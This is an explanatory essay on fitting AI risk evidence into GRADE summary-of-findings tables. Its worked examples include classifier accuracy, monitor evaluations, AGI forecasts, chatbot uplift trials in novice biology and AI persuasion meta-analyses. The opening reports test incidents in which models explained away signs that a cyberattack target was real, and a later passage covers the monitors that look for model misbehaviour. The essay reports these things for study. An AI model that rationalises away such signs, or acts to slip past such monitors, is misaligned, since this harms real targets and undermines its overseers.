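The finding "models explain away signs that a target is real" could be a row in a summary-of-findings table. If it rested only on Anthropic's four incidents, the evidence would be weak on both adequacy and relevance, since all four took place in tests built by the same outside company. A rater would also note that the developer was interpreting its own model's transcripts.

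Claims that something has never happened are much harder to establish. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This should not be reported as a rate of four in 481 million, because a model without internet access could not have caused such an incident. Confidence that there were no others as severe depends on how often the search misses incidents, and an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set that contained the fourth.

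### Accuracy tables for classifiers and monitors

A search for incidents is a kind of test, like a scan for tumours. So is a classifier, a program that blocks requests it flags as misuse. Schünemann and colleagues explain that GRADE counts tests as interventions because using a test has consequences. If a trial compared a chatbot with and without its classifier and counted the harm that followed, the result would fit a standard row. Usually the only evidence is about how often the test gives the right answer, which belongs in an accuracy layout.

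Accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of real misuse attempts that the classifier blocks, and specificity is the share of harmless requests that it lets through. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and one request in 1,000 is a misuse attempt. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are misuse attempts, and the classifier blocks 90 of them and misses 10. The other 99,900 are harmless, and it wrongly blocks 1% of them, or 999. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for misuse that is ten times rarer.

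| Result per 100,000 requests | If 1 in 1,000 is misuse | If 1 in 10,000 is misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse blocked (hits) | 90 | 9 |
| Misuse let through (misses) | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked (false alarms) | 999 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests let through | 98,901 | 98,990 |
| Share of blocked requests that are misuse | 8% | 1% |

Even with a specificity of 99%, about 11 of every 12 blocked requests are harmless. This is clear from the counts but not from the two percentages alone. The counts also depend heavily on how common misuse is, which is why GRADE's accuracy tables often show results for more than one assumed frequency. A full table would give one certainty rating to hits and misses, which depend on sensitivity, and another to the other two counts, which depend on specificity.

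Developers choose how to trade misses against false alarms. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, so its classifiers would still block some harmless requests. Pogorelec reports that the next version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic described its safeguards as equally strong.

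The total number of blocked requests can't show whether the safeguards still catch as much misuse. The hypothetical classifier blocks 1,089 requests, and a 55% cut would leave 490. If every request it stopped blocking was harmless, it would still catch 90 misuse attempts and would wrongly block only 400 requests. If correct and wrongful blocks fell in proportion, it would catch only about 40 misuse attempts. Both cases fit a 55% cut, but users would be safer in the first, and the accuracy table would show which one occurred.

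The row for misses is the hardest to fill. In the example, the classifier lets through 98,911 requests, and 10 of them are misuse, so a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would expect to find about one. Developers can avoid this search by testing the classifier on misuse attempts they have written themselves, but real attackers may write different ones, so raters would have to consider lowering the certainty of the sensitivity figure for indirectness. Raters should also ask whether a single request is the right unit. If each rephrased attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

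The layout would also suit other safeguards, such as the automated monitors that Anthropic uses to look for misbehaviour in its models' past activity. Its August risk report has an appendix on evaluations of these monitors. The first number to look for in such an evaluation is how many cases of misbehaviour the monitor missed.

### Forecasts and calculations

A forecast often looks suited to a row because it can come with a central estimate and a range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports on a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation,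 for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median date for superforecasters was 2047.

The range from 2039 to 2065 is not a confidence interval in GRADE's sense. Surveying ten times as many experts would give a more precise estimate of what experts think, but it might leave the date just as uncertain. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the same panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A larger sample would not shrink either half, because neither is sampling error.

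Forecasts need their own table, with columns for the exact question, the respondents, the survey date, the median and the spread. The exact question matters because a report that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the 80%. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives about 40%, which is clearly below even odds, although medians don't multiply exactly. The question also asked what the panel would come to agree on, which could differ from what is true. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented early results from the panel, found an error connected with this kind of framing, and the institute revised its report.

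The table should also have an empty column for what happened. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a METR benchmark of the longest software tasks that an AI model completes 80% of the time, measured in hours of a human expert's work. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR posted a result of 3.1 hours, so the forecast already looked cautious with more than seven months to go.

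Forecasts of a catastrophe rarely get this kind of feedback, but calculation can sometimes replace bare opinion. Brozek and colleagues set out how GRADE applies to the output of mathematical models, which are sets of equations that predict something from known or assumed inputs. Researchers build them when direct evidence is unavailable, unethical or too slow to collect. The simplest example is already in every summary-of-findings table, where the absolute effect is a relative effect multiplied by an assumed baseline risk.

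The usual five reasons for rating down apply to such outputs. The risk of bias depends on the soundness of the equations and on the evidence for each input. The rating for the inputs as a whole can be no higher than that of the weakest input to which the result is sensitive. Suppose someone estimates the yearly deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks by multiplying three numbers:

1. how many people attempt an attack;
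2. how much AI raises the chance that an attempt succeeds;
3. how many people a successful attack kills.

Trials might supply moderate-certainty evidence for the second number, at least for simple tasks. If the first number is a guess that rates very low, the inputs as a whole also rate very low, because a tenfold error in any of the numbers causes a tenfold error in the result. Another uplift trial could not raise that rating. Researchers can still use the calculation to see which input to work on.

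When several models address the same question, Brozek and colleagues advise researchers to report the range of results, lower the certainty if important differences are unexplained, and avoid counting a model twice because two teams ran it with different inputs. They also recommend describing the ideal model before looking for existing ones, so that the available data don't determine its structure. Their approach covers formal models and excludes back-of-the-envelope estimates, so an expert's unexplained "10% chance of catastrophe" would not qualify. The approach, which came out of a 2017 workshop, is only an outline and leaves the detailed criteria for each kind of model to later work.

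### Overall ratings

"The overall risk is low" cannot be a row because it is a conclusion from many steps, each with its own evidence. Anthropic recently changed its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", which it attributed in the Fable 5.1 system card to increased uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. A GRADE table would show this as a fall in certainty, in a separate column from the estimate.

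Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's judgements about whether a new model has crossed a risk threshold "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. For Mythos 5.2, he agreed with the company about biological weapons and, tentatively, about misalignment. He disagreed about the automation of AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9. On biology, he wanted to know what score would have crossed the threshold, and GRADE raters likewise need a threshold or range before they can rate anything.

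A writer can still use tables for the steps that support the conclusion. Of the eight claims in Anthropic's August risk report, the one about covert capabilities could use rates from tests, and the ones about mitigation could use accuracy tables for monitors. The seventh claim, that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, means roughly that its list of what could go wrong omits nothing important. No study could quantify that, so it should stay in the text as a judgement, with reasons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report, has a separate part for the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss-of-control risks, which makes such judgements easier to find. The reasoning that connects the steps belongs in a structured argument, such as a safety case, with the tables as its evidence.

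### Outcomes that nobody has studied

One objection is that tables favour outcomes that are easy to measure. A trial on a harmless laboratory task provides an effect, an interval and a rating for a row, but there are no such entries for a pandemic that someone starts with the help of AI. A busy reader could finish the table without realising that a pandemic was one of the risks being considered.

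GRADE's reply is the rule that an outcome chosen in advance keeps its row even if no study exists. Guideline panels also rate each outcome as critical or as important but not critical, so a table for them can record that a row matters even when it is empty. A hypothetical table about chatbots and biological weapons might include these rows:

| Outcome | Importance | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
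| Deaths from a biological attack | Critical | No studies | No rating possible |
| A novice makes a dangerous pathogen | Critical | No studies, because the research would be unsafe and probably illegal | No rating possible |
| A novice completes a harmless task that needs similar skills | Important, as a stand-in | Randomised trials | Rated down for indirectness |

This answers part of the objection, because the gravest outcomes come first and readers can see that the only filled row is a stand-in. The empty rows also limit what the authors can claim. Under GRADE, as Brozek and colleagues note, the overall certainty of the evidence for a decision can't be higher than the lowest certainty for any critical outcome. A report therefore could not describe the evidence on chatbots and biological weapons as moderately certain based on laboratory trials alone. However, nearly every table on catastrophic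 risk would then have the lowest overall rating, so only the ratings of individual rows could separate well-studied risks from neglected ones.

Readers may also take "no studies" to mean "no danger". The cell should state that the effect is unknown and distinguish a lack of studies from studies that recorded no events. If an event never occurs in a number of independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is roughly three divided by that number. The trials of flight stockings recorded no deaths among 2,821 passengers, which suggests that their risk of death was at most about 1 in 1,000. A thousand uneventful test runs of an AI model would put the upper limit on the risk per run at about 3 in 1,000 under the conditions of the test. A developer would need about three million uneventful runs to show that the risk was below one in a million, so even a lot of reassuring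 evidence may leave little to put in the rows for the gravest outcomes.

A panel can still make a decision when a row is empty. Schünemann and colleagues point out that strong recommendations can follow from evidence of low or very low certainty, because a panel also weighs the size of the possible harm and what people value. Forecasts and modelled estimates can also inform the panel if the report keeps them in separate tables, so that readers don't mistake them for trial results.

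The reply is weakest on the choice of which outcomes to list. Cochrane's limit of seven rows forces authors to leave some out, and they can't list a harm that nobody has imagined. In a developer's report on its own model, the people choosing the outcomes also have an interest in the result. The rule about empty rows would expose outcomes that the developer listed but never studied, but not those it left off the list.

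## Filling in the effect columns

Once authors have chosen their outcomes, they can fill in the effect columns for any yes-or-no outcome with two formulas:

- Risk with the intervention = baseline risk × risk ratio
- Absolute effect = baseline risk × (risk ratio − 1)

A negative absolute effect means fewer events, and a positive one means more. To get the confidence interval for the absolute effect, authors repeat the calculation with the lower and upper limits of the ratio's confidence interval.

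Checking a published row this way can expose a mistake. In the table on flight stockings from Schünemann and colleagues, stockings cut symptomless clots among high-risk passengers from 20 to 2 per 1,000. With a baseline of 20, the ratio's interval of 0.04 to 0.26 should give a range of 1 to 5 per 1,000. The table gives 1 to 8, which matches a baseline of 30, the high-risk figure in a note under the table. Someone probably changed the baseline and forgot to recalculate the interval.

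### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory biology. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either chatbots and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants spent eight weeks on five harmless tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus. The chatbots were the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

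The table below gives three results from the trial. It leaves out the certainty column, which needs judgement as well as arithmetic.

| Outcome | Chosen in advance? | Internet only | Chatbots and internet | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Absolute effect per 1,000 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | Yes, as the primary outcome | 5 of 76 (66 per 1,000) | 4 of 77 (52 per 1,000) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 14 fewer (50 fewer to 107 more) |
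| Completed the cell-culture task | Yes, as a secondary outcome | 42 of 76 (553 per 1,000) | 53 of 77 (688 per 1,000) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 136 more (16 fewer to 342 more) |
| Completed a "typical" task, estimated by a statistical model | No | No single baseline | No single figure | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Not calculated |

In the first row, 5 of 76 people with the internet alone completed the core sequence, so the baseline risk is 66 per 1,000. GRADE tables use the word "risk" even when the event is a success. Multiplying 66 by 0.79 gives 52 per 1,000 with chatbots, and 66 × (0.79 − 1) gives 14 fewer. For the interval, 66 × (0.24 − 1) gives 50 fewer and 66 × (2.62 − 1) gives 107 more.

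This is very weak evidence that chatbots hold novices back. If one more person in the chatbot group had finished, the ratio would have been 0.99. Only nine people in the trial completed the sequence, so the interval runs from a large drop in the completion rate to more than a doubling.

Hong and colleagues also calculated the difference between the groups directly rather than from the ratio. They got the same central figure, 14 fewer per 1,000, but a different interval, from 99 fewer to 69 more. The interval can include a drop larger than the baseline of 66 completions per 1,000 because that baseline is an estimate from 76 people, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 145. The direct method allows for this uncertainty. The two formulas treat the baseline as exact, so their intervals leave the uncertainty out, as Schünemann and colleagues warn.

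The direct interval better describes what happened in this trial. GRADE tables are built around the ratio because authors need it to estimate the effect for people with a different baseline. If the two intervals differ as much as they do here, a note should give both.

### Why the tables show a ratio and a difference

Relative effects tend to vary less than absolute effects across groups of people. Schünemann and colleagues cite three studies of medical trials that support this, and therefore recommend pooling ratios. But readers can't tell from a ratio alone how many people an intervention affects.

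The forecasts made for the Active Site trial show how much the difference can matter. In a companion study, biology experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group would complete the core sequence. That is a risk ratio of 2.25, or 150 more completions per 1,000. The predicted ratio is inside the trial's interval, which goes up to 2.62, so someone who saw only the relative effect could say that the trial hadn't ruled out the forecast. But the predicted absolute effect is well outside its interval, which goes up to only 107 more per 1,000. The forecasters could still be right that chatbots double a novice's chances, but they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed.

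A ratio also depends on whether authors count successes or failures. For cell culture, the chatbot group had 25% more successes than the internet group, or 30% fewer failures. For the core sequence, it had 21% fewer successes, or 1.5% more failures. Both descriptions in each pair are correct, so a writer could choose the more or the less alarming one. The absolute difference is the same size either way, which for the core sequence is 14 fewer successes or 14 more failures per 1,000. Authors also have to use the same event throughout a row, because multiplying a ratio for failures by a baseline for successes gives a meaningless number.

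### Marking the outcomes chosen in advance

The Active Site trial's results can support different opinions. Hong and colleagues registered the core sequence as the primary outcome before participants started work, and the chatbot group did slightly worse on it. That group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on cell culture, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

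The table should include both the cell-culture row and the core-sequence row, and show which one the researchers had committed to. The cell-culture row alone would suggest a useful gain, while the core-sequence row alone would suggest no gain and leave out most of what the trial measured. With four secondary outcomes and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 19% if the outcomes were independent and chatbots made no difference. Hong and colleagues did not adjust for this because they regarded each task as a separate skill.

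The choice of which participants to count can matter as much as the choice of outcome. The cell-culture row above counts all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 with chatbots completed the task, compared with 40 of 64 without. The ratio is 1.28, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.63 that no longer includes 1 (no effect). Hong and colleagues had planned this as a supporting analysis, so it should go in a table note or in a row labeled with the participants it covers.

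The third row comes from an analysis that Hong and colleagues added because so few people had completed the tasks. They fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, so that results on one task could inform the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind, the model gave a ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). The range is a 95% credible interval, meaning that under the model, the true value has a 95% probability of being inside it. Its upper end is the same as the core sequence's, but the two intervals come from different calculations.

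The same model also gave an estimate for the core sequence, a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Anyone filling in that row could report either 14 fewer completions per 1,000, from the raw counts, or 21 more, from the model. The model's estimate is higher because it draws on the tasks where the chatbot group did better. This is a reasonable use of scarce data, and it may well be closer to the truth than comparing four people with five. But researchers who choose a method after seeing the results could favour one that gives a more interesting answer, even without meaning to. Labelling the row "not chosen in advance" lets readers allow for that.

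The row for a typical task has no absolute effect because the tasks have no typical baseline. In the internet group, completion ranged from 66 per 1,000 people on the hardest task to 776 per 1,000 on the easiest. Applying the risk ratio of 1.42 to the first figure gives 28 more completions per 1,000. Applying it to the second gives a total of 1,102 per 1,000, which is impossible. Risk ratios above 1 often produce impossible totals when the baseline is high.

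A note should also record any changes to an outcome. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one core task after the trial had ended, because the supplies they had provided made the original mark unrealistic. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have used the change to favour either side. Without a note, a reader comparing the registration with the results would have to work that out alone.

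### When the baseline is unknown or tiny

A trial gives the baseline for its own participants, but an AI risk report is usually about other people. Guyatt and colleagues say the baseline should come from studies that are representative of the people in the question. Such studies may not exist for a harmful act that few people have attempted.

Authors can then show what the ratio would mean at several baselines. Schünemann and colleagues allow up to three for each outcome. The table below applies the trial's ratio for the core sequence to four baselines. Two are wrong guesses people made before the trial, the third is the trial's result, and the last is an invented figure for a much harder task.

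| Source of the baseline | Baseline per 1,000 | With chatbots per 1,000 (95% interval) | Absolute effect per 1,000 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 188 | 149 (45 to 493) | 39 fewer (143 fewer to 305 more) |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 120 | 95 (29 to 314) | 25 fewer (91 fewer to 194 more) |
| Internet group in the trial | 66 | 52 (16 to 173) | 14 fewer (50 fewer to 107 more) |
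| Hypothetical harder task | 1 | 0.8 (0.2 to 2.6) | 0.2 fewer (0.8 fewer to 1.6 more) |

The ratio is 0.79 in every row, but the upper end of the absolute effect falls from 305 more per 1,000 to fewer than 2 more. The researchers assumed a baseline nearly three times the true one, even though they had consulted experts and run a pilot. Anyone who has to guess a baseline for a report should expect errors at least that large.

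Very low baselines also need a larger denominator. Rounded to whole numbers, the effect in the last row would be "0 fewer per 1,000", which looks like proof that chatbots make no difference. Per 100,000 people, the effect is 21 fewer, with an interval from 76 fewer to 162 more.

A small absolute effect may still matter if the outcome is a catastrophe or if many people attempt the task. Suppose 5,000 people attempted the harder task. At a baseline of 1 in 1,000, about 5 would succeed without chatbots. The trial's interval would allow 1 to 13 successes with chatbots, and if each success could start an epidemic, that range would not be negligible. The table should therefore give the number of people the rate applies to, or mark it as unknown.

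All of this assumes that the ratio stays the same as the baseline changes. The supporting evidence comes from medicine and may not carry over to long technical tasks. If a chatbot made each of three independent steps 1.25 times as likely to succeed, it would make the whole sequence 1.95 times as likely to succeed (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25). Ten such steps would make it more than 9 times as likely. The ratio from a short task could therefore greatly understate the effect on a long one. It could also overstate the effect if the long task included a step that almost everyone failed and that chatbots couldn't help with.

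The formulas fail when the baseline is zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is zero. If no novice could do a task without AI and 3 in 1,000 could do it with AI, the risk ratio would be undefined, but the absolute effect would be 3 more per 1,000. Many of the most serious worries about AI concern abilities that people don't have today. For these abilities, a report should give the difference directly. Schünemann and colleagues permit this in rare cases where there is good reason to expect the difference, rather than the ratio, to stay constant.

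Separate rows are useful when readers can tell which group they are dealing with. A table on chatbots and laboratory work might have one row for complete novices and another for biology students, with the same ratio but different baselines. Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that the effect on cell culture depended on participants' previous biology experience, although the trial was too small to rule it out. Almost all the participants were beginners, so a row for trained virologists would need a ratio from another study.

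### "4.16 times more accurate"

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Their main result is that novices with chatbots were "4.16× more accurate" than novices with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio, though the wording makes it easy to enter in a table as a risk ratio.

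The odds of an event are the share of cases in which it happens divided by the share in which it doesn't. If 20% of answers are correct, the odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, while a risk ratio compares the shares.

The odds ratio and the risk ratio are close when the event is rare. For the core sequence in the Active Site trial, which few people completed, the odds ratio is 0.78 and the risk ratio is 0.79. For cell culture, which more than half completed, the odds ratio is 1.79 and the risk ratio is 1.25. A reader who mistook that odds ratio for a risk ratio would think chatbots had raised the success rate by 79% rather than 25%.

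There are two signs that 4.16 is an odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues label its interval as an odds-ratio interval in their results section, though not in the abstract. They also report that chatbots raised accuracy from approximately 5% to over 17%, after adjusting for variability. If 4.16 were a risk ratio, a baseline of 5% would become 21%. To convert an odds ratio, authors need a different formula:

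- Risk with the intervention = (odds ratio × baseline risk) ÷ (1 − baseline risk + odds ratio × baseline risk)

An odds ratio of 4.16 gives 18% with a baseline of 5%, and 17.3% with a baseline of 4.8%. The reported figures therefore fit an odds ratio. A risk ratio of 4.16 would require a baseline of about 4% to produce 17%.

How much the mistake matters depends on the baseline.

| Baseline per 1,000 answers | Correct with chatbots if 4.16 is an odds ratio | Correct with chatbots if 4.16 is a risk ratio |
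|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 42 |
| 50 | 180 | 208 |
| 200 | 510 | 832 |
| 500 | 806 | 2,080 (impossible) |

At the study's average baseline, the absolute effect is 130 more correct answers per 1,000 (72 more to 216 more). Treating 4.16 as a risk ratio would give 158 more, overstating the gain by about a fifth, and the error would be much larger on easier questions. The risk ratio that belongs in the table is about 3.6, which is still a large effect. "3.6 times as accurate" is also clearer than "times more accurate", which some readers take to mean an increase on top of the original amount.

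Two other cells in the row need care. The baseline is a share of answers, so the absolute effect should be "per 1,000 answers" rather than "per 1,000 people". The study had only 57 participants, so putting the number of answers in the participants column would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Ten people with mostly non-scientific backgrounds worked through all the written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with chatbots and sometimes without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one coding task each.

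An average over such different tasks also hides how much the effect varies between them. On a test about handling human pathogens, novices scored 41% with chatbots and 10% without. On a long virology design problem, they scored 53% with chatbots and 58% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots didn't help there because everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start. If there is enough space, the table should give each main type of task its own row.

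This study found a large gain, while the Active Site trial found no clear gain in completing the core sequence, even though both used chatbots of about the same age, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both results could be right, because choosing correct answers on a screen is a different outcome from getting an experiment to work. Both belong in a table about novices and biology, but in separate rows, because averaging them would give an effect on an outcome that neither study measured.

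### Outcomes on a scale

Some outcomes are amounts rather than events. If the unit is familiar, the table can give the difference between the two groups' averages without converting it further. For example, in the Active Site trial, the chatbot group completed the cell-culture task about 6 days earlier on average, with an interval from 1 to 11 days.

Changes in opinion are harder to report because researchers measure them on different scales. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared AI with human persuaders, using 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Nine estimates used a 5-point scale, two used a 101-point scale, and one counted how many people went along with the persuader's answer in a quiz. A one-point change is much larger on the 5-point scale than on the 101-point scale.

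The usual solution is a standardised mean difference. For each study, researchers divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. A result of 1 means the groups differ by one standard deviation, whatever the scale. Hölbling and colleagues used a version called Hedges' g, which corrects slightly for studies with few participants. Their pooled result was g = 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Positive numbers mean AI was more persuasive.

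Few readers have any feeling for 0.02 of a standard deviation. *Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses*, a guide to presenting such results, advises against using these units on their own and suggests converting them to a scale that readers know. The conversion is a single multiplication:

- Difference in points = standardised difference × standard deviation of the chosen scale

On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, with an assumed standard deviation of 25 points, the difference is 0.02 × 25, or half a point in favour of AI, with an interval from 1.2 points in favour of humans to 2.3 points in favour of AI. A note has to state the assumed standard deviation. The assumption makes little difference here, since a standard deviation of 15 would give 0.3 points and one of 35 would give 0.7.

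Authors can also turn the scale into a yes-or-no outcome, which Guyatt and colleagues suggest when the units mean little to readers. For example, if answers follow a bell curve and exactly half of the human persuaders' audience ends up supporting a policy, then with g = 0.02, 8 more people per 1,000 would support it after hearing from AI, with an interval from 19 fewer to 37 more. This result has the same form as the other rows in the table, but it depends on those two additional assumptions.

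Standardised differences depend on how much participants vary as well as on the size of the effect, and no conversion can fix this. Suppose a message moves opinion by 5 points in two studies. In the first, participants hold similar views and the standard deviation is 10, so the standardised difference is 0.5. In the second, views vary widely and the standard deviation is 25, so it is 0.2. A meta-analysis of standardised differences would treat these results as different, even though the message worked equally well in both studies.

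The comparator is also easy to forget, so the row label should be "change in opinion, AI compared with human persuaders". A difference of 0.02 means that AI and human persuaders had about the same effect on average, but both could have been very persuasive or not persuasive at all.

AI was more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others, even though the interval around the average is narrow. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76%, so about three quarters of the variation between the estimates is more than chance would explain. The interval reflects only uncertainty about the average, and a new study could easily get a result outside it.

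Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the topic, or the format (conversation or single message) explained the variation. None had a clear effect on its own. When they analyzed all three together, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was 0.49 standard deviations lower in single messages than in conversations, or about 12 points on the assumed 100-point scale. This estimate is fragile because it was only 0.05 when they tested format alone. They also warn that 12 estimates are too few for this kind of analysis, so the table should not have separate rows for conversations and single messages on this evidence.

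### Why a newer persuasion study needs its own row

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An author updating the table has good reasons to keep this result out of the meta-analysis's pool, even though it seems to contradict the meta-analysis.

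The interventions are different. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, and the models in their studies range from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer study came more than a year after that search ended. An average across old and new systems would not describe either group accurately, and the many participants in the older studies would shift it towards the results for models that hardly anyone uses now.

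The comparators differ too. Hackenburg and colleagues chose exceptionally persuasive people and professional persuaders. The meta-analysis includes whatever human persuaders or human-written messages each study used. Beating a professional is a stronger result than matching an ordinary writer, and readers couldn't tell from a shared row which of the two had happened.

The outcomes differ even more. Ten of the 12 estimates in the meta-analysis measure what people said they thought, one measures what they intended to do, and one measures what they did. Donating costs money, so someone may agree with an appeal and still give nothing. The donation result is also a ratio, so converting it to an absolute effect would require a baseline. Tripling the average gift adds 20 cents if the baseline is 10 cents, but 20 dollars if it is 10 dollars.

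Comparisons of AI models also suggest that "persuasion" covers several abilities. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same 15 models. If the tests measured one ability, they should have ranked the models in roughly the same order, but the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

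Part of the disagreement came from models that refused some tasks, mostly those that called for manipulation. A refusal counted as zero, so a model could score low because it refused, even if it was able to persuade. Most of these tests used other AI models as the audience, which makes them weak evidence about people. But many borrow their tasks and measures from studies of people, so Dementaviciute and colleagues think the same problem may affect those studies. A row labelled only "persuasion" is therefore too vague. A label such as "Money donated after a conversation, AI compared with professional canvassers" would let readers know what the number measured.

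## Rating certainty and writing down the reasons

Raters fill in the certainty column last, and they need an exact question before they can start. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests treating AI safety tests like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. The Active Site trial measured how many novices completed harmless laboratory tasks with and without chatbots. Someone could use it to answer either of these questions:

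- The trial question: did mid-2025 chatbots help these novices with these tasks?
- The threat question: do today's chatbots help a malicious novice make a dangerous virus?

Most readers of an AI risk report care about the threat question, but the trial gives direct evidence only on the trial question. The report therefore needs two sets of certainty ratings for the same numbers, one for each question.

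The ratings below are illustrative and don't come from the trial's researchers or a GRADE panel. They cover a single trial, whereas a real profile would cover every trial found by a systematic search. Each row starts at high certainty because the trial randomly assigned who got the chatbots.

### Risk of bias

In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt and colleagues recommend a checklist with two steps for each safeguard against bias. Raters first check whether the researchers used the safeguard. If not, they judge whether its absence could have distorted the result.

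The Active Site trial had most of the usual safeguards. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and the study staff couldn't see the assignment list. Two coordinators who knew which group each participant was in collected the samples, but the staff who tested the samples received those from both groups intermixed.

The participants knew which group they were in, so people in the internet group, who had no chatbots, might have become discouraged. Hong and colleagues found that this group grew more convinced over the eight weeks that chatbots would have helped. But the two groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, and 64 people in each attended nearly every session.

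The other 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as not completing the tasks. If they had stayed and finished at the same rate as everyone else, each group would have gained about one completion. The risk ratio for the core sequence would have changed only from 0.79 to 0.82, so "not serious" is a fair judgement for this column.

Hong and colleagues also warn that participants chose which tasks to attempt, and that some tasks opened only after others were complete. This makes it hard to say why chatbots helped or didn't help with a particular task. It doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the analysis counts everyone in their randomly assigned group, including people who never tried the task.

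### Inconsistency and publication bias

Inconsistency can't be rated when there is only one trial, so the inconsistency cell should say "one trial". Readers could take "not serious" to mean that several trials had similar results.

Publication bias is harder to judge. Guyatt and colleagues say raters should suspect it when the evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, partly funded this trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. However, Hong and colleagues registered the trial in advance, so outsiders would have known if the results had never appeared.

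Research on dangerous biology may also go unpublished because of the ethical risks of publishing it. The advisory board had to consider these risks before it authorised publication. A board might withhold a trial that found a large gain on a dangerous task, and the published trials would then understate the danger. There is no sign that this has happened, so the entry in the cell is "undetected", but reviewers should ask about it in a full review.

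### Imprecision

To judge imprecision, raters need to know the smallest difference that would matter, which GRADE calls the minimal important difference. For a symptom such as pain, researchers can ask patients. Laboratory uplift has no agreed figure, so suppose the smallest difference that would matter is 30 novices per 1,000.

The estimate for the core sequence is 14 fewer completions per 1,000, which is smaller than the threshold of 30 for an important effect. In *Rating certainty when the target threshold is the null*, Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues advise that when an estimate is this close to zero, raters should rate their certainty that there was little or no effect, rather than their certainty in a benefit or a harm. The estimate would be precise enough to support that claim only if the whole interval were between 30 fewer and 30 more. The interval runs from 50 fewer to 107 more,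 so it includes both an important loss and an important gain. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt and colleagues usually rate down two levels in this situation, which lowers the certainty for the core sequence from high to low.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could change the result because the trial had only nine completions. Hong and colleagues calculate that if chatbots had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

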